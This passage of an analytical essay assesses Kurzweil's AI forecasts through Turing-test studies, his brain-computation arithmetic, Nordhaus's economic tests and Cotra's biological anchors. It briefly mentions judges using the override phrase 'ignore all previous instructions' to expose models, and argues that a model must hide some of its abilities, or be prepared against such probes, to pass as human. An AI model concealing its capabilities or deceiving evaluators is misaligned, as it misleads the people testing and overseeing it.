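Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and set no time limit. They expected the model to struggle because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions instead of inventing a character for it. Each of the 36 judges sent written questions to a person and the model, and saw both answers together.

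In their final verdicts, 47 percent of the judges were right, 44 percent were wrong and 8 percent were undecided. The researchers had said beforehand that a result no different from chance would count as a pass, so the model passed. But there were so few judges that, by the usual statistical standard, the data would fit anything from a lead of about 36 percentage points for correct verdicts to a lead of 30 points for wrong ones.

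A typical judge in the Finnish games asked only five questions. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, closer to the wager in length, but participants spent part of that time answering questions themselves. A judge in the wager could ask dozens of questions, follow up on weak answers and return an hour later to something the candidate had said at the start.

| Test | Time and questions | Judges | Result |
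|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | 5 minutes for two candidates | Students and online recruits | GPT-4.5 taken for the human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, third study | 15 minutes for two candidates | Online recruits | Models still passed |
| Rahimov and colleagues, harder test | 5 minutes for two candidates, with a bonus | Online recruits | Small Llama model taken for the human in 29% of games |
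| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit, but about five questions | Volunteers from a university's database | GPT-5.2 taken for the human in 44% of verdicts |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's wager | 2 hours for each of four candidates | Three people whom the committee selects | Computer must fool two judges and rank level with or above two foils |

The choice of judges may matter as much as the time. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried tricks known to confuse language models, such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. In Finland, judges who probed for the known limits of such models also tended to do better. Those who went by writing style were wrong more often than right, and tended to assume that colloquial Finnish came from a person. Kapor's side has a say in who sits on the committee, so it can press for judges who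 know what to look for. But a company that wanted to win the wager could prepare a model for those tricks.

### Was Kapor right about experience?

Kapor expected that questions about what it is like to be human would expose machines, but so far they have not done so reliably. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective. They suggest that models are trained on so much text about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate such answers. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on signs of a body and physical surroundings did no better than chance, and those who looked for a personal history or feelings did only slightly better.

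But one result favours Kapor. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. People who know an experience well may notice what a general audience misses. Two hours would give a judge time to find such a subject, although the comparison would help only if the human foil knew it too.

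Knowing too much can also be a weakness. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's studies came from judges who noticed that one candidate didn't know something any AI should know, and correctly concluded that it was the person. A model therefore has to hide part of what it can do. A machine could answer specialist questions better than most people and still lose the wager because it was bad at pretending to be human.

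### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of future events, has a question on the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor. The 524 forecasters gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030 (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

The same page lists the results of related questions:

- **A "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test**, meaning lengthy conversations with knowledgeable judges who try to catch the machine out. The median forecast was April 2029. The forecasters put a quarter of the probability after December 2033.
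- **Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040.** Forecasters gave this a 96 percent chance.
- **Turning $100,000 into $1 million within a few months** by trading on a retail website, on a single instruction and before 2030. Forecasters gave an AI a 12 percent chance of doing this.

The median of April 2029 is close to Kurzweil's date, but it means the forecasters thought a later date almost as likely as an earlier one. It is also hard to reconcile with the 85 percent for the wager, which is a similar test. The two questions had different forecasters, and some may have expected the committee to be lenient.

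To win the wager, Kurzweil needs a capable machine, someone to pay for the sessions or wait for the final one in 2029, and the committee's agreement on the details.

The low figure for making a million dollars is a reason for caution about the broader versions of Kurzweil's forecast. The task takes months of planning, dealing with suppliers and recovering from mistakes, and most forecasters who expected machines to converse like people by 2029 did not expect them to manage it. If he means that machines will be able to do any human job, his forecast is much bolder than the one he bet on.

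### The route he did not expect

Kurzweil expected the software for 2029 to come from brain research, but developers did not need a working model of the brain's language regions to build the language models that pass short Turing tests. They trained large neural networks to predict the next word in vast collections of text, then adjusted the networks with feedback on their answers.

Brain research did contribute some ideas to AI. Artificial neural networks date to the 1940s, when researchers first described simplified neurons mathematically, and studies of animal vision later influenced the design of networks that recognize images. But these ideas are much older than the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google engineers trying to improve machine translation.

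In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a way of recreating the powers of the neocortex. He explains that these networks were impractical for decades because training them took too much computation, and that they began to work once computing became cheap enough. This fits his general view that more computing power leads to more intelligence. He now attributes most of the progress to cheap hardware, whereas in 2005 he considered it necessary but thought a decade of brain research would have to follow.

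Language models resemble the neocortex only loosely. Both have layers and learn increasingly abstract patterns, but a language model learns from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and engineers chose its structure because it performed well. So if a computer passes the test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power, but mostly wrong about where the software would come from. The slow progress in understanding the brain that Allen and Greaves predicted would also have mattered much less than either side assumed.

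### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often supports his forecasts by citing his record. The Russian profile repeats his claim that 86 percent of his predictions come true. The figure comes from his 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, which together make 86 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers check the 1999 book's predictions. They found roughly as many of the predictions for 2009 wrong as right, which Armstrong considered a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019, dividing the book's chapter on that year into 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers gave about 3,000 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false, and more than half of the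 ratings were outright "false".

The volunteers were not experts, and many of the predictions were loosely worded, so they had to use their judgement, as Kurzweil had when he scored himself. But they had less reason to be generous, so their scores are a better guide than his. Their scores suggest that his forecasts became less accurate the further ahead he looked. Predictions that came true a few years late counted as false, and Kurzweil tends to predict things too early.

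The forecast for 2029 has held up better than most of those for 2019. Kurzweil recalls that when he first announced it in 1999, Stanford University held a conference to discuss it, and attendees thought human-level AI would take about 100 years. By late 2026, his estimate of 30 years looked much closer than theirs. If human-level AI arrives a few years after 2029, in line with his other missed forecasts, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil would still have come closer than almost anyone else at the time.

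## How does the same figure lead to a Singularity in 2045?

Kurzweil multiplied his estimate for one brain by ten billion people to get a total for humanity. He chose 2045 because he expected the computing capacity built that year to be a billion times that total. The formula in his appendix gives a date about four years later, and he never explains why the threshold should be a billion when he expected machines to match humanity in the early 2030s. In his 2024 book he kept the date but predicted a much smaller expansion of intelligence, by a factor of millions.

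### From one brain to all of them

The calculation comes near the end of chapter 3 of the 2005 book.

1. Ten billion brains at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps.
2. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing, and Kurzweil expected this to reach $1 trillion (10^12 dollars) by 2030.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 cps. A trillion dollars is a billion times as much money, so it buys 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps. Each year's new machines then equal the whole human race.
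4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, and the same trillion dollars buys 10^35 cps.
5. Dividing 10^35 by 10^26 gives 10^9, or a billion.

Kurzweil leaves spending at a trillion dollars from 2030 onwards, so the entire billionfold rise has to come from cheaper computing.

### Do the dates agree with the rest of the book?

Kurzweil describes the same years several times in the book, and his figures differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

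| What Kurzweil writes | cps for $1,000 | What his formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, $1,000 of computing matches about a thousand brains | 10^19 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys the equivalent of ten brains | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^19 (for 2032) |
| By the mid-2040s, $1,000 matches all human brains | 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^24 (for 2045) |
| Around 2049, $1,000 matches all human brains (appendix) | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

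Under the formula, a trillion dollars in 2045 buys 2.4 × 10^33 cps. That is 24 million times the combined capacity of all human brains, but only about a fortieth of the billionfold excess Kurzweil claims for that year. A few pages before he sets the date, he writes that $1,000 will buy more than the capacity of all human brains by 2050, which is more consistent with the appendix than with his claim for 2045.

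Four years is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead, but the growth rate implied by the main text is harder to accept. To get from 10^17 cps in the early 2030s to 10^26 in 2045, price-performance would have to double about thirty times in twelve to fifteen years, or once every five or six months. Even with the shrinking doubling time in Kurzweil's formula, each doubling in that period takes eight to ten months.

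Kurzweil may have counted special-purpose chips and borrowed computers in the later figure but not the earlier one. He writes that with their help $1,000 would probably buy 10^20 cps in the early 2030s, and from there computing power would have to double only every seven to nine months to reach 10^26. But counted the same way, machines would already outproduce humanity a thousandfold in the early 2030s. Borrowing computers also doesn't increase the world's total computing power.

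Kurzweil is inconsistent about money too. In the main text, he says the world spends $100 billion a year on computing and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030, but in the appendix he says the resources available for computation are "already about one trillion dollars per year".

### Why a billion?

AI Impacts found the choice of threshold puzzling. A billionfold excess might serve as an upper bound by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but nothing in the argument explains why the transformation would not happen sooner. Kurzweil passes over the early 2030s because, he says, machines will not yet have profoundly expanded human intelligence. Yet he also argues that machines with only humanity's capacity would be more powerful than humanity, because they share skills, remember accurately and always run at full speed, while people use their 10^26 cps poorly, which makes the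 long delay harder to justify. AI Impacts adds that having some advantages over people does not show that a given machine is better overall.

On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity differently, as the point at which machines, redesigning themselves faster and faster, advance technology too quickly for people with unenhanced minds to follow. Such a point might well exist, but its date would depend on how quickly machines improve their own designs, a rate that the calculation of 10^35 cps leaves out.

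AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares the computing capacity built in one year with all the brains alive in that year, when he should have used the capacity of all the machines then running. The group thought the two capacities would be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years, and a simple calculation supports this. If machines last four years and each year's production is 2.7 times the last, roughly the pace of Kurzweil's formula in 2045, the machines in use have about 1.6 times the capacity of the newest year's production. Correcting the error would make his date several months earlier.

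The threshold matters far more. The table assumes a trillion dollars in annual spending and 10^16 cps per brain. The last two columns start from the 2026 price of 8-bit arithmetic on the RTX 5090 graphics card and apply the two growth rates from the hardware record, Kurzweil's from 2024 and Epoch AI's.

| Yearly production compared with all human brains | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 16 months from 2026 | Doubling every 2.6 years from 2026 |
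|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2037 | 2047 |
| A thousand times | 2034 | 2050 | 2072 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2063 | 2098 |
| A billion times | 2049 | 2076 | 2124 |

At the growth rate Kurzweil reported in 2024, the billionfold year comes about three decades after 2045. Spending ten times as much would make the dates in that column a little over four years earlier, and using his later estimate of 10^14 cps per brain would make them nine years earlier. That estimate puts humanity's total at only 10^24 cps, and a trillion dollars would already buy about 40 percent of it in 2026.

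### The energy for 10^35 calculations

Even an ideal conventional computer, using only Landauer's minimum energy for erasing information, would need about 2 × 10^15 watts to perform 10^35 operations per second. This is about a hundred times the power humanity now uses, and it would run only the machines produced in one year.

Kurzweil proposes to get around the limit with reversible computing. An ordinary logic gate may take in two bits and put out one, so the inputs can't be worked out from the output, and the lost information leaves as heat. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the program backwards to its starting state. In principle, only copying the answer and correcting errors need energy. Kurzweil reports that engineers had demonstrated reversible logic and measured the expected savings, but the chips in the price record of the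 past twenty years are not reversible.

He also describes Eric Drexler's design for a reversible computer made of tiny moving rods, which would perform 10^21 cps in a cubic centimetre. To get 10^26 cps for $1,000, a buyer would need 100 litres of these computers at one cent per cubic centimetre. The forecast for the 2040s therefore depends on an old trend continuing and on a manufacturing technology that did not exist in 2005.

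### Can calculations per second be added across brains?

Even a correct total of 10^35 cps would measure only capacity. Kurzweil calls the result "intelligence", but a billion times the calculations does not necessarily mean a billion times the intelligence. Another passage in the same chapter shows why. He calculates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10^42 times a second. That is 10^16 times his figure for the human race if each change counts as a calculation, yet the rock does no useful work because its structure is essentially random.

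Kurzweil handles such cases with what he calls the equivalence principle, which says that if a simpler method gives the same result, only that method's calculations should count. Applying this to his world totals would shrink the figures for both people and computers by unknown amounts, because millions of people know the same things and solve the same problems, and millions of computers run copies of the same programs. Many of those computers play video or store accounts.

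Groups of people do not think like one larger brain, either. People gain by pooling their thinking, but far less than in proportion to their numbers, partly because they can exchange ideas only as fast as they can speak, write and read. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. By Kurzweil's measure they had 50,000 times his computing capacity, but Kasparov won. The game was hard, though, and the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone.

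Computers exchange information much faster than people do, and one machine can pass on everything it has learned to another by copying a file. So a given amount of machine capacity might achieve more than the same capacity spread over separate human brains. Either way, the ratio of 10^35 to 10^26 gives little idea of what the machines could do.

### An economist's test

If machine intelligence were about to overtake humanity's, economic growth should accelerate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) modeled such an acceleration and looked for early signs of it in economic data.

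The model depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, spending shifts towards capital as capital becomes cheaper or more productive. Below 1, the work that still needs people limits overall growth. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a typical simulation assumed a constant supply of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. In the simulation, capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

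The standard equations for this kind of economy show why. As capital takes over, output approaches c × A × K, where K is the amount of capital, A is its productivity and c is a constant. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output and we ignore wear and tear, then dK/dt = s × c × A × K. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate of capital does too. Kurzweil's double exponential comes from the same equation, with knowledge in place of capital and the resources devoted to computing in place of productivity.

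A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarizes six of Nordhaus's tests.

| If a singularity were near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would rise | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100 percent | It was rising by about 0.5 percent a year, so it would take roughly a century |
| Capital would become very cheap | Apart from computers, its cost was falling slowly |
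| The stock of capital would become large | It was slowly falling relative to output |
| Information technology would dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
| Wage growth would accelerate | It was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. One commenter on the post agreed that the results were evidence against an early date, but thought the paper used a small amount of fairly short-term data and made strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy.

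The results are weaker evidence against Kurzweil than they look. Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015. By Kurzweil's formula, a trillion dollars that year bought about one three-thousandth of humanity's computing capacity, too little to change wages or productivity across an economy. Someone who accepted every step of Kurzweil's argument would have expected the same results. The tests become more informative as 2045 approaches, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators based on them. The lab warns that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

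Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that AI was contributing heavily to productivity growth, citing rising output and falling employment in the information and communication industries. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* was more sceptical, reporting that generative AI was involved in only 5.7 percent of work hours by mid-2025. Both could be right, because figures for one industry can change well before those for the whole economy.

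Economists also disagree about whether runaway growth is possible. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes recent models in which tasks that machines do badly act as "weak links" and hold growth back even after AI has automated much of production and research. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite result in a theoretical model where data make machines more productive and more machines generate more data, until output becomes unbounded in finite time. Neither result includes a forecast of the year when runaway growth would occur.

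Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimated how much growth would justify companies' spending on AI. Their answer was about 7 percent a year in the long term, with a great deal of risk. At that rate, the economy would be three to four times its present size by 2045, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. Kurzweil has not offered a comparable figure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that he is reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth.

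### A millionfold instead of a billionfold

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date but describes the event differently. He predicts that people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that the nonbiological part of their minds will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, he writes, "we will extend our minds many millions-fold". He had already used nearly the same words on Lex Fridman's podcast. Elsewhere he had promised to multiply intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines, a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

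The new claim also makes a different comparison. In 2005 Kurzweil compared a year's production of computers with the whole human race, whether or not anyone had connected a brain to those computers. In 2024 he compares an enhanced mind with the same mind before enhancement. At his later estimate of 10^14 cps per brain, a millionfold expansion takes 10^20 cps per person. For ten billion people the total is 10^30 cps, one hundred-thousandth of the 10^35 in the old calculation.

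This target is much easier for the hardware to reach. If the price of 8-bit arithmetic keeps improving at Kurzweil's sixteen-month rate from its 2026 level, 10^20 cps will cost about $12,000 in 2045. At Epoch AI's slower rate, it will cost about $1.5 million. On Kurzweil's assumptions, many people could afford the computing, although buying it for ten billion people would cost about as much as the world economy now produces in a year.

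The main difficulty here is connecting brains to computers, rather than building the computers. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to link brains to layers of virtual neurons, and no amount of cheap computing would supply that link. The result would also be harder to check, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a person has become a million times more intelligent, whereas a year's chip production can be compared with 10^35 cps. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the book, called his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

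Kurzweil does not mention in the book's introduction that the factor has changed. When Science Friday asked him whether the Singularity might come earlier, he said he was sticking with 2045, though he thought a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

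## What did later forecasters keep of the method?

Forecasters after Kurzweil kept estimating the brain's computation, but they used the estimate to work out how much computing is needed to train an AI system. They also gave probabilities instead of one year. Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 leave the brain out and extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do. These forecasts still predict the year when a rising curve will cross a threshold, and choosing the threshold is still a judgement.

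### A pattern older than Kurzweil's book

Moravec had made a forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He put the brain at 10^13 operations per second, extended the trend in computer speed and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010. Kurzweil used the same method, but his estimate for the brain was a thousand times higher, he projected faster growth in computer speed, and he focused mainly on when a $1,000 computer would match the brain.

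Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second, the speed Moravec thought human-level AI required, in the early 2000s, well before his forecast date of 2010. Human-level AI did not follow, either then or in 2010.

The basic objection to such forecasts, as Carlsmith states it, is that doing what the brain does takes software as well as hardware, and the software may be very hard to create. He adds that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and offered further arguments about it. When he published his estimate in 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times the speed he thought would probably be enough, but nobody had software that would make it do what the brain does.

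He then restates the objection for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. A computer that can run a finished system may be far too slow to train it, because training means running the system a huge number of times. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games of Go. But forecasters can calculate the amount of computation that training needs. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so this amount reflects part of the difficulty that Kurzweil had to judge separately.

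Kurzweil's influence on these forecasters shows more clearly in the question they ask than in their numbers. Carlsmith starts from Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts but makes his own estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky, whose essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the whole approach, recalls Kurzweil spending millions of dollars in the 2000s to promote graphs of Moore's law as the central story about the future. He says his own early work was partly a fight against that story.

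### Cotra's estimate of the cost of training

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) drew on the work of Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford the computation to train such a system, and for her main estimates she reasoned as follows.

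1. **Speed.** Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She allowed the AI system ten times as much, since engineers' designs may be less efficient than the brain. That makes 10^16, the same as Kurzweil's figure, though she reached it by another route.
2. **Size.** Neural networks have adjustable connections, called parameters, and each network design does a fairly steady amount of arithmetic per parameter. At the ratio she assumed, a system running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
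3. **Examples.** Larger networks need more training examples. How much each one costs depends on how long the system has to run before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length.

For simplicity, suppose the system needs one example per parameter. If each example lasts 30 seconds, training takes 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 operations. If each lasts a year, as it might for a system learning to run a company, training takes about 10^38. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

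The brain estimate matters more in forecasts based on training than it did in Kurzweil's. A system that does more arithmetic per second also has more parameters and needs more examples, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes roughly a hundredfold error in the computation needed for training.

Cotra could not tell which comparison with biology was right, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI lists the results.

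| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median, operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
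| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, assuming that the typical ancestor's nervous system was about the size of a nematode worm's. The lifetime and evolution medians differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

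The genome anchor starts from the same 750 million bytes as Kurzweil's argument that the brain's design is simple. Cotra doubted that it would help, because to train so few parameters and still get a brain's worth of computation, researchers would have to learn how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally compact. She also checked the anchor against a smaller system. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and she estimated that a system with that many parameters and a tenth of a mouse brain's size would cost only about $2.25 million to train to learn new video games as quickly as a person. Nobody had built such a system, despite various attempts.

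She then estimated when anyone could afford these totals. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

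### Running 10^16 for a lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Kurzweil's thinking, and it can be recalculated with his figure. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^16 calculations per second would perform about 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 calculations in that time.

Cotra's lower brain estimate gives a total of 10^24. She did not expect that to be enough, so she multiplied it by a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27. One reason was that AI systems of the time needed far more experience than a person gets. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like. Her final median is higher still, at 10^28, because she gave less probability to totals so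 low that a rich company could already have paid for them.

A machine running at 10^16 cps would need the full 32 years to do 10^25 calculations. To finish in one year, it would have to run at about 3 × 10^17 cps. Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy that speed in about 2027, four years after it buys 10^16 cps. So if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, and if his price curve were right, accounting for training would barely have changed his forecast.

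The table compares the lifetime totals with the computation developers have used for training. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are third-party estimates because their developers did not publish totals.

| System or calculation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Lifetime at Cotra's 10^15 | 10^24 |
| PaLM, Google's language model (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
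| **Lifetime at Kurzweil's 10^16** | **10^25** |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, from xAI (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's lifetime median | 10^28 |

Training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed a five-minute Turing test, took about four times the lifetime total of computation. There are good reasons not to make much of this match, though it looks striking.

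When training runs match the computation a brain does in a lifetime depends on the estimate used for the brain. Kurzweil's later figure of 10^14 calculations per second gives a lifetime total of 10^23, which AlphaStar's training had already used in 2019. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17, gives 10^26, which developers passed around 2025. Training runs grew so fast between those years that almost any date in the period matches some reasonable estimate of the brain.

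Similar totals can also come from very different kinds of learning. GPT-3 did far less computing on each sentence than a brain would by Kurzweil's figure, but needed far more sentences. It was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Cotra equates to about a hundred lifetimes, or 10^11 seconds, of experience at human reading speed. Training took about 3 × 10^12 operations for each of those seconds, one three-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

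Machines began to pass short Turing tests with training totals much closer to Cotra's lifetime anchor than to any of her others, though she had given that anchor the least weight. But she was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and her totals assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, as later data suggest, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is more than her median for the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4's release was not transformative in this sense.

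A blog post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, defends the lifetime figure for a future in which human intelligence turns out to depend on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, which researchers have yet to discover. Once they found it, the post argues, training might plausibly cost under $10 million, and industrial-scale systems could be less than ten years away. The post also argues that Cotra's thousandfold increase counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP/s already includes the extra computing needed to imitate tissue on a chip. The true factor might even be below one, because simulating neurons can take much more computing than reproducing their function directly, as when one line of code for a sine wave replaces a simulation of 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm.

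This is close to the route Kurzweil expected. Cheap training would shorten the wait after the discovery, but, like his forecast, it provides no basis for predicting when the discovery will come.

### Does AI have to compute as a brain does?

Yudkowsky thinks that corrections like Cotra's cannot fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written as a series of imaginary debates, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they would reject comparisons of computation just as quickly if they knew how a brain and a future AI each use it.

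On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so at some point it will drop below what is available, but forecasters cannot tell when by measuring a brain.

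He makes the same complaint about Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra. Cotra does include better algorithms, but she treats them as steady improvements to one approach, whereas he expects researchers to find entirely different approaches. She assumes that the computation needed for a task halves every two or three years. He finds it absurd that, by this assumption, someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that reached professional level at Go a decade later, with just 8 to 16 times its computing power.

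The comparison with energy is a good argument against treating a brain estimate as a requirement, but a weaker one against using the estimate as a rough guide, because computation is more closely connected to ability than energy is. Developers have found that neural networks improve fairly predictably with more training computation, and no similar relationship holds for energy use.

Yudkowsky also notes that Cotra's median of about 2050 was thirty years after her report, which fits a half-joking rule, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that every AI forecast puts the date thirty years away. Kurzweil's date of 2029 fits too, since he first announced it in 1999, but he has not kept moving it later, as the joke implies forecasters do.

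Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, gave the main reply in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. If a crude and very expensive way of training transformative AI would work, and it becomes affordable in 2050, researchers will probably have such an AI by then, through either that method or a cheaper one they found earlier. Better ideas can only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's point about growing knowledge is compatible with the estimate if people read the estimate as a loose upper limit.

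Yudkowsky had anticipated this. The limit holds only if the crude method works at all, and he suspected it would not. He expected language models of GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however much computation developers added. Karnofsky thought something close to that design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender.

So far the evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, finds that AI has kept improving mainly through more computation and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. The post still credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion. He had argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, either because existing methods succeeded early or because researchers found better ones, and the first explanation now looks likely.

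Karnofsky's reading of the estimate is not enough to support Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029. If 10^16 cps is enough to run the right program, that sets an upper limit on the hardware needed, but an upper limit on the date also requires an estimate of what it takes to find the program. Even a sound upper limit of 2029 would not be a reason to expect human-level AI in that year instead of 2025.

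### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Most of the error in Cotra's dates came from her growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a later version of her model against data from Epoch AI. "Effective" computation, meaning the amount used in training adjusted for better algorithms, was projected to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than 200-fold.

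Cotra's largest mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. She had assumed they become about 30 percent more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, but the measured rate was about 200 percent. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When Crox put the measured rates into the later model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

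Her estimates of the brain mattered much less. According to the same post, dropping all the anchors except a human brain learning tasks of hours to days would give nearly the same dates. The growth rate also mattered more than the brain estimate in Kurzweil's hardware forecast, though he set the rate too high and she set it too low.

### What forecasts use now

Forecasters have largely replaced brain estimates with the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long people take to do it. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put this "time horizon" at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

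Forecasters then choose the horizon at which they expect something important to happen. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI could begin to seriously speed up its own development once its horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. A working month is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take two years at METR's average rate for 2019 to 2025, one every seven months. They would take about 14 months at the rate AI Futures has estimated for recent progress, one every four months or so.

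This calculation has the same form as Kurzweil's. It uses a doubling time to project when a curve will reach a threshold, and the answer is again very sensitive to the doubling time. It improves on his by tracking time horizons, which rise when software gets better as well as when hardware does, so forecasters no longer have to guess separately when researchers will learn to write the program. But the record covers only a few years, compared with Kurzweil's century of computer prices, and tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring may be a poor guide to the rest of human work.

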